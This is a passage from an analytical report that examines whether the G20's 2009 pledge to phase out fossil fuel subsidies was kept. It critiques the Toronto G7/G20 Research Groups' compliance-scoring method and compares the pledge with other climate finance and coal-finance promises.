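All three series were much higher in 2022 than in 2024. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up fuel prices. Where governments held consumer prices down, the gap between consumer and market prices widened without any new policy, and many governments also adopted new measures. The OECD counted 284 emergency measures with a cost in 2022 and 192 in 2024, about two-thirds as many, while their annual cost fell from $164 billion to $58 billion. The number of measures is better evidence about policy than the totals, because governments must decide to start or stop each one. In North America, petroleum subsidies in 2024 were six times their 2021 level, according to an IISD article republished by Impakter as *The $1.2 Trillion Problem* (2026).

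Part of the apparent fall after 2022 comes from a change in the data. At the United States' request, the OECD removed US figures for every year from its 2025 edition. The $1.4 trillion for 2022 comes from an earlier edition, so it is not comparable with the $1,031 billion for 2023. The Fossil Fuel Subsidy Tracker uses IMF estimates for the missing US figures, according to IISD's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies Explained*. IISD puts the world total at $1.7 trillion for 2022 and $921 billion for 2024. Its 2022 figure was $1.5 trillion before better data and an inflation adjustment raised it, according to Impakter.

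Most of the figures for the G20 alone also come from IISD. Its 2020 scorecard, published with two partner organisations, estimated that support fell 9% from 2014–2016 to 2017–2019. The scorecard counted public finance and state companies' investment as well as subsidies. Changes in fuel prices alone could cause a fall of that size, so it is weak evidence of reform.

G20 fossil fuel subsidies hit a low point in 2020, during the pandemic. By the OECD's inventory method, they then rose from $147 billion in 2020 to $190 billion in 2021, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Support for fossil fuels almost doubled in 2021*. Producers received $64 billion of the 2021 total, more than in any earlier year the OECD had tracked. IISD's *Fossil fuel subsidies hit $1.3 trillion despite government pledges to end them*, which uses a wider count, reported that G20 subsidies more than quadrupled in one year to $1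 trillion in 2022.

G20 fossil fuel subsidies totaled $794 billion in 2023, according to IISD. Emerging economies had nearly halved their subsidies in a year, while those of advanced economies had grown by almost 15%. Much of this difference probably comes from the kinds of subsidy each group uses, and it doesn't show that emerging economies took the pledge more seriously. Many of them hold fuel prices below the world level, so their subsidies shrink automatically when the world price falls. Advanced economies rely more on rebates and tax cuts, which continue until governments end them.

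The newest full-year totals from all three organisations are for 2024, and the 2026 totals will almost certainly be higher. War with Iran disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and pushed crude oil above $100 a barrel. By 7 April about 43 countries had responded with measures such as price caps, subsidies and fuel tax cuts, according to the IISD article in Impakter. Fickling's *Who’s really keeping fossil fuels alive?* cites a United Nations Development Programme projection of about $1.1 trillion in subsidies for 2026, or $1.43 trillion if oil averages $110. The G7 also missed its own 2025 deadline, according to TPI Centre's *Fossil fuel subsidies after 2025* (2026).

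### Reforms in India, Indonesia and Canada

World totals can hide large changes in single countries. India used to sell kerosene and cooking gas at a loss, which cost the equivalent of 1% to 2% of GDP. From 2013 the government freed fuel prices and concentrated the remaining subsidies on the poor. By 2023, India had cut its fossil fuel subsidies by more than 70% since 2014, according to an IISD article published that year in RiEnergia. The article came after the 2022 price spike, so the reform seems to have survived it.

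It is less clear how much is left to reform. IISD put India's fossil fuel subsidies for 2024 at $67.5 billion, behind only China and the European Union among the large importers it studied, according to Exame's *Em meio à guerra, mundo gasta 2,5 vezes mais com combustíveis fósseis* (2026). The two IISD figures may use different definitions, so the second does not show that the reform was reversed.

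The evidence suggests that the G20 did not motivate India's reforms. Skovgaard interviewed current and former officials from the finance and petroleum ministries, and all of them gave mainly fiscal and economic reasons. They said the subsidies strained the budget and increased oil and gas imports, and there were cheaper ways to help the poor. Low oil prices allowed the government to deregulate fuel prices without causing protests. India was sceptical of the pledge because it objected to treating subsidies as an environmental issue. Skovgaard also found 138 articles on subsidy reform published in two Indian newspapers between 2009 and 2019. Only one linked the G20 with reform in India, and it was about India's membership of the group rather than the pledge.

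Indonesia set the prices of oil products and electricity below market levels. These subsidies peaked at more than 20% of public spending in 2014 and fell to around 5% by 2019. Joko Widodo, who became president in 2014, ended the petrol subsidy and reduced those for diesel and electricity, but did not change support for producers. Cash payments compensated poor households. According to the 2019 peer review, subsidies had been rising again, so the reform lasted only in part.

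Indonesia supported the pledge, and finance ministry officials told Skovgaard that failing to meet it would be politically embarrassing. This is the best evidence of G20 pressure in either of these two large reforms, but it is weak, because officials have some reason to tell a foreign researcher that they care about international commitments. Indonesia had also been trying to reform its subsidies since 2000, nine years before Pittsburgh. Skovgaard concludes that domestic economic concerns drove the reforms.

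The pledge's influence is easier to see in Canada, though its effect on spending is harder to find. Hizliok and colleagues found that Canada was the only G20 country with published guidelines for identifying "inefficient" subsidies. It had also set itself a 2024 deadline. IISD credits the Canadian framework partly to the G7 and G20 commitments. The wording makes this plausible, because a government that only wanted to save money would not need a test for "inefficient". However, IISD does not say how much spending Canada cut as a result.

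Apart from Canada, Hizliok and colleagues found a deadline in domestic policy only in Germany and Italy. Brazil had a domestic commitment without a date. India and Indonesia were among thirteen countries with no domestic commitment to a phase-out and no published inventory. If the pledge had caused the big reforms, the reforming countries would probably have written it into their own policies. These are only a few cases, but they fit the officials' accounts better than the idea that the G20 caused the reforms.

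### The case for an indirect effect

A better argument for the pledge is that it changed what people outside the G20 did. Before Pittsburgh, fossil fuel subsidy reform was a subject for a small number of specialists. Skovgaard reports that the G7, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and the North American Leaders' Forum later adopted similar commitments, and argues that they would not have done so without the G20's. In 2010, New Zealand started the Friends of Fossil Fuel Subsidy Reform, a group deliberately made up of countries outside the G20. Sweden and Finland later volunteered for peer reviews within it.

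The United Nations development goals adopted in 2015 include one to "rationalize inefficient fossil fuel subsidies that encourage wasteful consumption". Skovgaard thinks the G20 did not directly inspire this goal but made it easier to adopt, because so many countries had already accepted similar language. Later United Nations climate conferences adopted the language too. Two small groups, the G7 and the North American forum, added deadlines to the promise. The United Nations goal, which covers nearly every country, mentions neither a phase-out nor even the "medium term".

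A norm like this could affect subsidies without anyone citing the G20. Once officials accept that cheap kerosene is a subsidy, they have to defend it as one. The pledge also helped produce the information that reformers need. The OECD's inventory, which grew out of work the G20 had encouraged, now documents more than 1,700 measures in 52 economies. The World Bank also gave the subject much more attention, but not until a few years after Pittsburgh, and Skovgaard attributes this as much to interest among the bank's staff and member countries as to the G20's request.

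The argument about data is stronger than the argument about norms, because the inventories exist and anyone can use them. But such data depend on governments' consent. The United States, which wrote the pledge, has now had its own figures removed from the OECD's inventory.

Evidence that the norm changed spending is much harder to find. The norm also did not reach the public in most of the countries Skovgaard studied. Of the 310 articles on subsidy reform he found in two Indonesian newspapers, one linked the G20 with reform in Indonesia. In Denmark, which belongs to the Friends group but not to the G20, two of 56 articles made such a link. Any influence the norm had came through officials and international organisations. Skovgaard concludes that the effects were significant internationally and more limited at home, and that the pledge did not by itself bring about any major reform.

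The joint pledge may also have indirectly slowed some reforms. In Clean Energy Wire's *Fossil fuel subsidy phase-out stalls*, a critic named Della Maggiore accuses governments of using international complexity and worries about competitiveness as an excuse to delay action at home. If that criticism is right, a pledge with no deadline could have helped ministers put off reform by promising to act when other countries do. As with the hopeful version of the indirect effect, this is plausible but nobody has measured it.

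### What a fair comparison would need

Pass-through, the share of a change in the world price that reaches consumers, would be a better starting point for estimating the pledge's effect than the subsidy total, because governments control pass-through but not the total. In the petrol example, the reference price rose by 30 cents. The government that reformed raised the pump price by 15 cents, a pass-through of 50%, while the government that did nothing had a pass-through of zero. Black and colleagues already estimate pass-through for their price projections and find that it is typically 60% to 100%. A researcher could compare it before and after 2009. Taxes and payments to producers would need separate treatment because pump prices do not show them.

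The comparison would have to start well before 2009. India had been liberalising its economy since the early 1990s, and a government that is already freeing prices will probably continue for a while whether or not it makes a pledge. The comparison would also need countries outside the G20 with similar budgets, fuel imports and politics, to show how governments that had not made the pledge responded to the same oil prices.

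Comparison countries without a similar commitment are hard to find because the pledge spread so widely. Some countries outside the G20 had joined the Friends group or made the APEC commitment within about a year, and nearly all had accepted the United Nations goal by 2015. If the norm-spreading argument is right, the pledge influenced the comparison countries as well, and the difference between them and the G20 would understate its effect. The comparison is probably most reliable for the first few years after Pittsburgh.

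Subsidies jumped during the 2022 energy crisis, but this does not prove that the pledge failed, because governments might have spent even more without it. The pledge allowed "targeted support for the poorest", such as cash payments to poor households. If G20 members relied more on these payments, and less on price caps, than similar countries outside the group, that would be some evidence that the pledge influenced them.

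The available figures on targeting cover the world or mixed groups of countries, and they are discouraging. The OECD found that most support for consumers in 2024 was still not systematically targeted at those in need. Black and colleagues estimate that the poorest fifth of households receive 8 cents of every dollar spent on explicit subsidies. Their data cover 87 countries but leave out some of the largest subsidisers, including Russia and Saudi Arabia. IISD names Egypt, Thailand and South Korea as governments that responded to the 2026 price shock with targeted help instead of blanket subsidies. Of these, only South Korea is in the G20.

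## How the G7 and G20 Research Groups score compliance

Fossil fuel subsidy totals depend on the price of oil as well as on policy, so they are a poor guide to whether governments kept a promise. The G7 and G20 Research Groups in Toronto instead score what governments do. After each summit, their analysts look for laws, budgets, programmes and statements that match what the leaders promised, and give each member a mark.

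The method builds on work by the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, who studied the promises that G7 leaders made from 1975 to 1989. The G7 Research Group has assessed compliance every year since the 1996 summit in Lyon, and the G20 Research Group began in 2008. The rules for both are in the Global Governance Program's coding manual, last revised in May 2026. John Kirton, who signed its preface, has added rules and dated many of them, so outsiders can see how parts of the method have changed.

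### Choosing about twenty promises

Analysts begin by dividing the summit text into separate commitments. They usually count actions joined by "and" separately, so a promise to import less energy by conserving it and by developing alternatives is two commitments. They count actions joined by "or" as one commitment, and usually do the same for a list after "including". A goal also has to be specific enough to measure. "Growth" qualifies because economists measure it by GDP, but "peace" or "prosperity" on its own is usually too general.

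By this count, G7 leaders made 15 commitments at Rambouillet in 1975, 128 in Lyon in 1996 and 150 at Kananaskis, Canada, in 2025. Leaders probably do promise more than they used to, but the Global Governance Program notes that its coders have also divided sentences more finely in recent years. A summit with a higher count therefore did not necessarily produce more promises.

The research groups don't have the staff to check 150 commitments for every member, so they assess a selection. The G7 Research Group assessed 20 commitments from the Kananaskis summit, and the G20 Research Group assessed 20 from Riyadh. Each group's academic and student leaders choose the commitments with partner institutions, and may ask non-governmental organisations to take part. They first look for important commitments that together cover the summit's main themes, each of its documents, and economic, social and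 security subjects. They then consider practical matters, such as whether a member could comply within a year, whether reliable information exists, and whether scoring rules would be easy to write.

These practical criteria are reasonable for a project that depends on volunteers, but they favour promises that are easy to keep or document. A promise to hold a conference by the spring meets them more easily than a promise to rewrite a tax code over ten years. The Global Governance Program acknowledges that the selection is not random and says it aims for a representative set. The size of any bias is unknown because nobody scores the commitments left out. Any bias has not been strong enough to exclude the subsidy promise, which analysts have assessed many times although no government could have kept it in a year.

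### Writing the rules and collecting the evidence

For each chosen promise, the director of compliance writes interpretive guidelines that break it into parts, define its words and describe what a member has to do for each mark. A member generally gets +1 for complete or nearly complete compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for no progress or for acting against the promise. The Global Governance Program describes the guidelines as the most controversial and most important part of the process. This is plausible, because the director has to settle questions that the leaders left open. For example, G20 leaders never agreed on what makes a subsidy "inefficient", but an analyst needs a definition to give France a mark.

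A zero can mean that the government started something and didn't finish it, or that something outside the executive branch stopped it. President Obama's failed attempts to get Congress to end oil tax breaks would be an example of the second. Canada has also received a zero on details of financial regulation because its constitution prevents the government from complying.

Analysts collect evidence for two to five months, using only online sources so that readers can check them. They look first at governments' own press releases and news items, then at international organisations, and then at major news outlets. Governments come first because no third party has yet interpreted their information, but a ministry is much more likely to announce a new solar programme than a new tax break for oil wells or a missed deadline. If analysts find far more than they need, a 2024 rule lets them stop at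 about eight actions, provided those are enough for full marks. If they find nothing after trying every source, they list the sources and give a score of −1.

The analyst weighs all the actions together and seldom gives a score for one alone. In 2020 Kirton added a scale for the depth of an action. Its domestic version runs from an official mentioning the promise, through assigning staff and money to it, to legislation, cabinet changes and enforcement.

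A government can also earn +1 for something it did before the summit. If leaders promise to ratify a treaty that one member has already ratified, that member gets +1 as long as it does not withdraw, because the Global Governance Program treats staying in the treaty as a conscious decision. This rule keeps governments that acted late from outscoring those that acted early, but it also means that part of a summit's score can come from actions taken before the leaders met.

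### From marks to a percentage

The analysts average the marks across members, which gives a number between −1 and +1. For the public, they often convert it to a percentage:

Percentage = (average + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

An average of −1 becomes 0%, an average of 0 becomes 50%, and an average of +1 becomes 100%. If all twenty G20 members announce a review of their subsidies and none finishes it by the next summit, each gets 0 for work in progress, and the published score is 50%. The score would also be 50% if ten members kept the promise completely and ten did nothing. A reader who sees "50%" will probably assume half the promise was kept, which need not be true in either case.

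The final score for the Riyadh subsidy promise has the same ambiguity. Ten members got +1, eight got 0 and two got −1, so the sum is 8, the average is 8 ÷ 20 = +0.40, and the percentage is 1.40 ÷ 2 × 100 = 70%. Any result with eight more +1s than −1s gives the same percentage. Eight members could have complied fully and twelve partially, or fourteen could have complied fully and six failed.

Some of the Global Governance Program's advice to readers still refers to an older scale of −100% to +100%, on which the Riyadh result is +40%. Both figures are correct but give very different impressions, so anyone comparing old and new reports needs to check which scale each one uses. The manual also suggests reporting the share of members at each mark. For Riyadh this would be 50% full, 40% partial and 10% none, which is clearer than either single number.

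The conversion causes another problem when the Program estimates a summit's impact on the world by multiplying each member's percentage by its GDP. The Program's example is the G20's emergency summit on COVID-19 in March 2020. Mexico's average score for that summit was zero, which converts to 50%, so its estimated impact is half of its GDP, or $619 billion. With the original score, its impact would be zero. Because the result depends so heavily on the choice of scale, it is not a measure of impact.

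### The Riyadh subsidy promise, member by member

The Riyadh promise had two parts, one on subsidies and one on the poor, and the scoring guidelines that Dawe and colleagues used reflected both. A member got +1 for promoting the phase-out of inefficient subsidies and giving the poorest sufficient support, 0 for doing only one of these, and −1 for doing neither. A government could therefore get half marks without acting on subsidies. India's entry lists one action, the handover of a one-megawatt solar plant to the Seychelles. The analyst wrote that India had supported the poorest but done nothing about its subsidies, so it got 0, which counts as 50%. A member that cut its subsidies drastically without protecting the poor would have received the same score.

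The explanations that accompany the guidelines are stricter than the guidelines. For full marks, they require policies or laws that address inefficient subsidies, and others that keep energy affordable. They describe a phase-out as action that causes a "statistically significant" reduction in the production and consumption of fossil fuels, but no country entry includes a test for this. They also define "the poorest" as poor people in each member's own society, but several analysts looked for foreign aid instead. Japan missed full marks because it had not supported "the poorest countries". Italy got credit for relief flights to South Sudan and Ethiopia. Turkey got credit for economic support for Libya, where the Turkish foreign minister had announced that Turkish companies would return.

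The United States got +1 for five things, all in 2021:

- In January, President Biden signed an executive order on the climate crisis.
- In February, the country rejoined the Paris Agreement.
- In March, Biden outlined a $2 trillion infrastructure plan with more renewable energy.
- In April, the United States hosted a summit of leaders on climate.
- In May, it attended a meeting of G7 environment ministers, who agreed to phase out new government support for carbon-intensive fossil fuel energy abroad.

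As the entry describes them, only the last of these concerns government support for fossil fuels, and it is another promise. None is described as help for the poor, although the verdict mentions "targeted support for poorest countries". Under the guidelines, this evidence justifies a score of 0 at most. France got 0, although its entry cites the same G7 meeting and also a law that ends certain export guarantees for oil and gas.

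Canada's +1 rests on sixteen items, none of which ends a Canadian fossil fuel subsidy. They include money for land restoration in developing countries and for a climate fund in Africa, which could count as help for the poor if foreign aid qualifies. Most of the rest are domestic climate policies, such as a review of fuel-efficiency standards for cars, C$15 million for electric buses, C$25 million for a carbon capture company, C$340 million for Indigenous-led conservation, and C$100,000 to raise awareness of zero-emission vehicles. Another item is Canada's attendance at the G7 ministers' meeting. Many of the items may well have reduced emissions, but the leaders had promised that separately, and the Research Group scored the Paris Agreement as its own commitment in the same report.

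Other entries contain evidence even less connected to the promise. Germany's includes a plan to complete its exit from nuclear power, and South Africa's includes a bill to expand gas exploration. Russia's entry does concern subsidies. It describes a draft strategy to reduce electricity cross-subsidies, which charge some customers more so that others can pay less. The strategy would reduce them because richer households use more power and so receive more of the benefit. Russia correctly got 0 under the rules because it had not yet done much about this, but as a result the member whose evidence dealt most directly with subsidies scored below Italy.

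A few months earlier, the *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Dawe, Noh and Ignatov, 2021) gave the same promise a lower score of +0.10, or 55%, for the period up to 22 May 2021. Between the two reports, Australia, France and Saudi Arabia went from −1 to 0, Turkey from 0 to +1, and the United States from −1 to +1. These changes add six points to the sum of the twenty members' scores, which raises the overall score by 15 percentage points.

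At least half of the six-point rise cannot come from anything governments are shown to have done after the interim period. The United States and Saudi Arabia account for three of the points, and every action that the final report lists for them took place before 22 May. France's law also dates from December 2020. The Research Groups publish interim reports partly to invite information that they have missed, so some of the changes may be corrections to interim scores that were too low. The American mark is harder to explain as a correction, since the evidence in the final report does not satisfy the rule for +1.

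### The subsidy scores since Pittsburgh

The G20 Research Group's scores for the subsidy promise vary a great deal between summits.

| Summit | Date | Months until the next summit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | September 2009 | 9 | 53% |
| Toronto | June 2010 | 4½ | 73% |
| Seoul | November 2010 | 12 | 63% |
| Cannes | November 2011 | 7½ | 82% |
| Los Cabos | June 2012 | 14½ | 79% |
| Brisbane | November 2014 | 12 | 28% |
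| Antalya | November 2015 | 9½ | 33% |
| Riyadh | November 2020 | 11 | 70% |

The seven scores from Pittsburgh to Antalya average about 59%. Analysts normally assess a promise from one summit to the next, and the table shows that this period could be much shorter than a year. Members had less than five months after Toronto, hardly enough time to pass a tax law, but they still scored 73%.

In November 2010, at the end of those same months, Oil Change International and Earth Track reported that no country had begun a reform because of the G20. Both results can be true, because a government can get full marks for continuing a reform it had already planned. A score of 73% is therefore weak evidence of new reforms. Earth Track concluded that the effort was failing in 2012, the year when the score for Cannes, the highest in the table, would have been due.

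The drop after 2012, the most striking feature of the series, probably does not mean that governments suddenly stopped trying. Oil prices fell by about half in late 2014, which made it easier to stop holding fuel prices down. Indonesia ended its petrol subsidy in January 2015, early in the period the Brisbane score covers. One country can move an average of twenty by at most five percentage points, so Indonesia's reform is weak evidence about the total, but the timing is odd if the score is supposed to reflect reform.

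A change of standard is a plausible explanation. The Global Governance Program has a special rule for this promise, under which "medium term" means five or six years from 2009. Until 2014 a member could comply by making gradual progress, even if it completed less than a sixth of the phase-out per year. After 2014 only members that have finished or will finish very soon get +1. Those that are close and taking substantial measures get 0, and all others get −1. Kirton dated the rule October 2016, after the Antalya period had ended, so the analysts for Brisbane and Antalya cannot have used this version, though they may already have held the same view.

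The guidelines for Riyadh do not use this rule. If Dawe and colleagues had applied it and the ten full marks had become zeros, the score would have been 45%. A strict application would have produced a much lower score, since the entries do not show ten members close to finishing. The rise from 33% for Antalya to 70% for Riyadh therefore does not show that conduct improved.

### How the subsidy promise compares with others

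Whole-summit scores are typically higher than the subsidy average. G7 members scored 72% on the 21 commitments assessed after Lyon in 1996, and 75% on the 20 from Kananaskis by late December 2025. G20 members scored 72% on 11 commitments from the March 2020 emergency summit after only two months. Germany scored highest at 95%, Mexico scored lowest at 50%, and the United States scored 59%. Against these averages, the 70% for Riyadh is ordinary, but the 28% for Brisbane is exceptionally low.

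The Global Governance Program suggests judging whether these averages are high by comparing them with how often politicians keep their promises at home. It cites the Polimeter, a project at Laval University in Quebec that tracks Canadian election promises. Four governments that took office between 2004 and 2011 had fulfilled an average of 33% of their pledges after one year, 64% after two years and 72% by the end of their terms. Justin Trudeau's government fulfilled 54% in its first year.

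G7 leaders appear to keep their summit promises as well in one year as Canadian governments keep election promises in a full term, though the comparison is unfair to the Canadian governments if the Polimeter counts only fulfilled pledges. The nearest equivalent in Toronto's results is the share of members with full marks, which was 50% for the Riyadh subsidy promise. Election promises are also meant to take about four years, according to the manual. Those who draft summit promises can choose ones that suit their existing plans, and they do not have to win votes with them.

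### Does the score measure compliance?

The most common complaint about scores like these is that they measure activity rather than results. The Global Governance Program responds by distinguishing several orders of compliance. The published scores cover first-order compliance, which is what governments do. Third-order compliance is whether those actions produce the outcomes leaders wanted, and fourth-order compliance is whether keeping one commitment helps or hinders others. The Program does not claim that a high first-order score means the problem is being solved. It also assesses members only against what they promised, even if critics think they should have promised something else.

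This is a good answer to the complaint about results. It does not help with the Riyadh marks, because many of the actions were not actions on subsidies. An analyst can ignore fuel consumption and emissions and still ask whether a government ended a tax break. The search for evidence is also lopsided. The general rules allow −1 for acting against a promise, but the Riyadh guidelines do not say how to treat a government that ends one subsidy and introduces two others. Analysts who mostly collect helpful actions will measure gross cuts in subsidies rather than the net change.

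Compliance scores don't show whether a summit caused a government to act. The Program warns that leaders often make the same promise elsewhere, for example in a speech to their own parliament, and that nobody can credit the summit without tracing how the decision came about. But its manual also describes the scores as a foundation for estimating a summit's impact, including "deaths delayed".

Promises that run for several years are hard to score annually. Analysts usually calculate how much a member should have done so far, but the Global Governance Program gives two incompatible ways of doing so. In one passage, it says that a promise made in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025 requires $20 billion each year. In another, it tells analysts not to assume equal yearly steps for money, because budgets tend to grow by a percentage. Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year on aid and promises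 to double this in six years. Equal steps require about $1.17 billion in the first year, while steady percentage growth requires about $1.12 billion. A government that spends $1.14 billion is behind by the first method and ahead by the second.

The Program also notes that breaking a promise may sometimes be wise, because circumstances have changed or people have learned a better way to solve the problem. This matters more when a promise is old. A government that ignores a fifteen-year-old target gets −1 whether it does so for good reasons or out of laziness.

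Missing evidence has a large effect on the result. Argentina and Mexico, the only two failures on the Riyadh promise, got −1 because the analysts found no evidence of action. For Mexico, Dawe and colleagues list searches of only the foreign and environment ministries' websites, although the finance and energy ministries handle fuel subsidies. For Argentina, they list the government's main portal and its pages on science and the environment. They also mistakenly wrote in Argentina's entry that Australia had taken no action, which suggests that nobody checked the entry carefully.

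The −1 scores for Argentina and Mexico may be right, since governments that did nothing would also have left no evidence. The Global Governance Program concedes that incomplete information probably lowers scores. In its report template, however, it instructs analysts to leave members without available data out of the average, which conflicts with the rule that missing evidence means −1. Leaving out Argentina and Mexico would raise the Riyadh score from 70% to 78%. The −1 rule is likely to favor governments that publish a lot in English and have busy press offices.

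The last weakness would be the easiest to fix. Researchers who ask people to grade texts usually have two of them grade the same material separately, and report how often they agree. The manual's chapters on measuring compliance and writing reports contain no such test, though they do provide for several people to review the guidelines and for team leaders and editors to handle the drafts. In the Riyadh report, each country's entry carries the name of a single analyst. The contrast between France and the United States, and the American jump from −1 to +1, are what one would expect if different people applied the same rule differently. But these are two cases from one commitment out of twenty, and a test might show that agreement is generally good. Until somebody runs one, differences of a few percentage points between members or summits deserve little weight. The same will be true of scores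 that grade governments on AI promises with undefined terms.

Part of the Program's defence is that it is open about its methods and their limits. It publishes the guidelines, the marks and the sources, admits that a three-point scale requires judgement, and asks readers for comments. Dawe and colleagues issued an updated version of their final report two weeks after the first. The criticisms above are possible only because the evidence for each mark is public, unlike the evidence behind the G20's own reviews of its promises.

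The other part of the defence is consistency. The groups have used a three-point scale for decades, and a scale that is too generous can still show which members and subjects do better. This argument would be more persuasive if the bias stayed constant.

For the subsidy promise, the standard for full marks after 2014 was much stricter in the manual than in the Riyadh guidelines.

### Adjusting for ambition

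Until recently the scores gave every commitment equal weight. Diana Juricevic, writing for the G7 Research Group in 2000, had tried to weight commitments by ambition. In March 2026 Kirton added an adjustment to the Global Governance Program's manual. Analysts halve a commitment's score if its verb marks it as low in ambition. Under this rule, the Riyadh subsidy promise would drop from 70% to 35%.

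For Kananaskis, the adjustment lowers the overall score from 75% to 61%. The twelve ambitious commitments averaged 78%. The eight others averaged 70% before their scores were halved and 35% after, so the real gap between the two groups is 8 points, and halving widens it to 43. The manual compares the 78% with the halved 35% and calls it perhaps paradoxical that members complied so much better with the harder promises. The 70% can be checked against the overall scores, since twelve commitments at 78% and eight at 70% average 75%, while twelve at 78% and eight at 35% average 61%.

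The scores after Lyon might still be interesting because they show a smaller gap in the same direction, apparently without any halving. The twelve ambitious commitments averaged 78% and the other nine averaged 60%. With so few commitments, a few generous or harsh marks could produce either this gap or the larger one. The adjustment is a useful reminder that keeping an easy promise is worth less, but no evidence supports halving the score rather than cutting it by a quarter or nine tenths.

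### Scoring outcomes instead

The manual's distinction between instruments and outcomes comes from von Furstenberg and Daniels, whose "welfare outcomes" include lower inflation and faster growth. Statistics can show whether inflation fell, with less room for an analyst's judgement, but not whether the government caused the fall. The Research Groups kept the distinction and emphasised what governments do. They could then score promises on subjects like health and gender equality, where outcomes take years to appear, but they had to rely more on judgement.

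Compliance with the subsidy promise could instead be scored by outcomes, using the OECD's inventory of fossil fuel support. The inventory shows that G20 support rose by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2021, roughly the period for which the Research Group gave a score of 70%. Judging the year a failure from the inventory alone would also be too simple, because fuel use and prices were recovering from the pandemic, and a tax break costs more when people buy more fuel.

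A better test would use the inventory's list of measures, not its totals. An analyst could list each member's subsidies on the day of the summit and check a year later which ones the government had ended, reduced or kept, and which new ones it had added. This would measure conduct, as the Toronto method is meant to, and neither the oil price nor a grant to Fiji would affect the result. It would not show whether the summit caused the changes, and it would miss subsidies that a government hides. But two analysts working separately would probably reach much the same answer.

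## Other climate pledges by leaders: which were kept, and why

The subsidy promise has scored worse than most G20 promises. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* (Kirton and Rapson) puts members' average compliance for summits from 2008 to 2018 at 71% across all subjects, 73% for energy and 69% for climate change. The seven subsidy scores from Pittsburgh to Antalya average about 59%, so the subsidy promise may be an unusually bad case by which to judge climate pledges. The Toronto marks are too uneven to settle this, but the same governments have made several other climate promises about money, and outsiders have tracked where some of it went.

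### The G7 sets a date for subsidies

At their May 2016 summit in Ise-Shima, Japan, the G7 leaders added a date to their promise on fossil fuel subsidies. They repeated their own commitment to eliminating inefficient subsidies, and added that they "encourage all countries to do so by 2025" (UNFCCC, *G7 Leaders’ Declaration Addresses Paris Agreement*). Most readers take 2025 as the G7's own deadline, although read strictly, the date applies only to the encouragement, and the G7 set no deadline for itself. The legal scholar Asmelash, in *The G7’s Pledge to End Fossil Fuel Subsidies by 2025*, called the pledge the first attempt to set a specific deadline for phasing out these subsidies, and later G7 communiqués treated 2025 as the group's own date. The G7 (2016) declaration also opens by claiming a "special responsibility to lead international efforts", which suggests the deadline was not meant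 only for other countries.

IISD noted that in the same declaration the leaders promised to facilitate investment in upstream development, which means finding and extracting oil and gas. Governments can do this without subsidies, but tax breaks for drillers are a common method.

The G7 did not agree on how to measure progress. After the deadline passed, the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics found that only five of the 71 countries it assessed still had an active commitment to phase out fossil fuel subsidies (reported in Sustainability Online, *Just five countries have deadlines to phase out fossil fuel subsidies*, 2026). IISD (2026) found subsidy reform in only 10 of the latest round of national climate plans, compared with 29 in the previous round, though some of the drop may be because few governments had submitted new plans.

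Because the G7 set a deadline, it clearly broke its promise at the end of 2025, whereas nobody can say when the G20 broke its "medium term" promise. No government suffered any visible consequence.

### A hundred billion dollars a year

At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. This was a promise under the United Nations climate convention, but the G7 countries were expected to supply much of the money, and their leaders repeated the pledge at later summits. From 2015, the OECD published figures on how much money had been mobilised.

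Developed countries first met their target of $100 billion a year in climate finance in 2022, two years late, according to the OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024). The total that year was $115.9 billion, up from $89.6 billion in 2021. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024.

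This was possible largely because the pledge was to "mobilise" money, which lets governments count private investment that their guarantees or loans helped to attract. That investment came to $30.5 billion in 2024, or 22% of the total. Loans made up 73% of the public money in 2023 and 67% in 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). The OECD counts loans at face value, so a $100 million loan that a country repays with interest adds as much to the total as a $100 million grant, although it costs the lender far less and may even earn it money.

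The promise also set only a total and did not specify who should receive the money. Low-income countries got 7% of the money in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. This may be a poor use of climate finance, but it does not break the promise.

The text also didn't divide the total among countries, so when the group fell short in 2020 and 2021, every government could point out that it had never promised a particular amount. Given this, it is surprising that the total rose at all. Public counting may have helped, since the shortfall came up regularly at climate conferences and the largest annual increase came just after the missed deadline. Multilateral development banks, which many governments own jointly, could also expand lending without every parliament voting for a larger aid budget. The OECD's count cannot show how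 much of the money governments would have spent anyway without calling it climate finance.

At Glasgow in 2021, developed countries also promised to double adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025, but it is more doubtful that they kept this promise. Down To Earth reports that adaptation finance was $34.7 billion in 2024, $5.8 billion short of the target. Closing that gap in 2025 would take growth of about 17%, when climate finance as a whole had just grown by 3%. The OECD plans to publish the final figures in 2027.

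Governments may also stop keeping the larger promise. New public funding pledged to developing countries for climate action fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). New pledges are not payments, so the OECD's totals will not necessarily fall as far, but governments have meanwhile adopted a larger goal for 2035.

### Public money for coal abroad

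In June 2021, at Carbis Bay in Britain, the G7 leaders promised to end new direct government support for coal power abroad by the end of that year. The promise covered aid, export finance and investment. The only exception was for "abated" plants, which capture their carbon dioxide. In Rome that October, the G20 leaders made much the same promise about international public finance for new coal plants, with the same deadline. These texts were much more exact than the subsidy pledge because they ruled out specific acts, such as a state bank lending to a new coal plant in Vietnam.

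The governments have largely kept their promise to end public finance for coal plants abroad. *Holding Course, Missing Speed* (Jones, Urazova and colleagues, 2025) found that the foreign energy finance of a group of mostly rich countries still included billions of dollars for oil and gas in 2023 and 2024, in breach of a wider pledge, but none for coal. The group does not include China, Japan or South Korea, which had been the largest public backers of coal plants abroad. In 2022, Japan withdrew support for planned coal plant expansions in Bangladesh and Indonesia. Chinese companies have continued to build some coal plants abroad, including plants that power Indonesian metal smelters, but a promise about public finance does not clearly cover plants built with other money.

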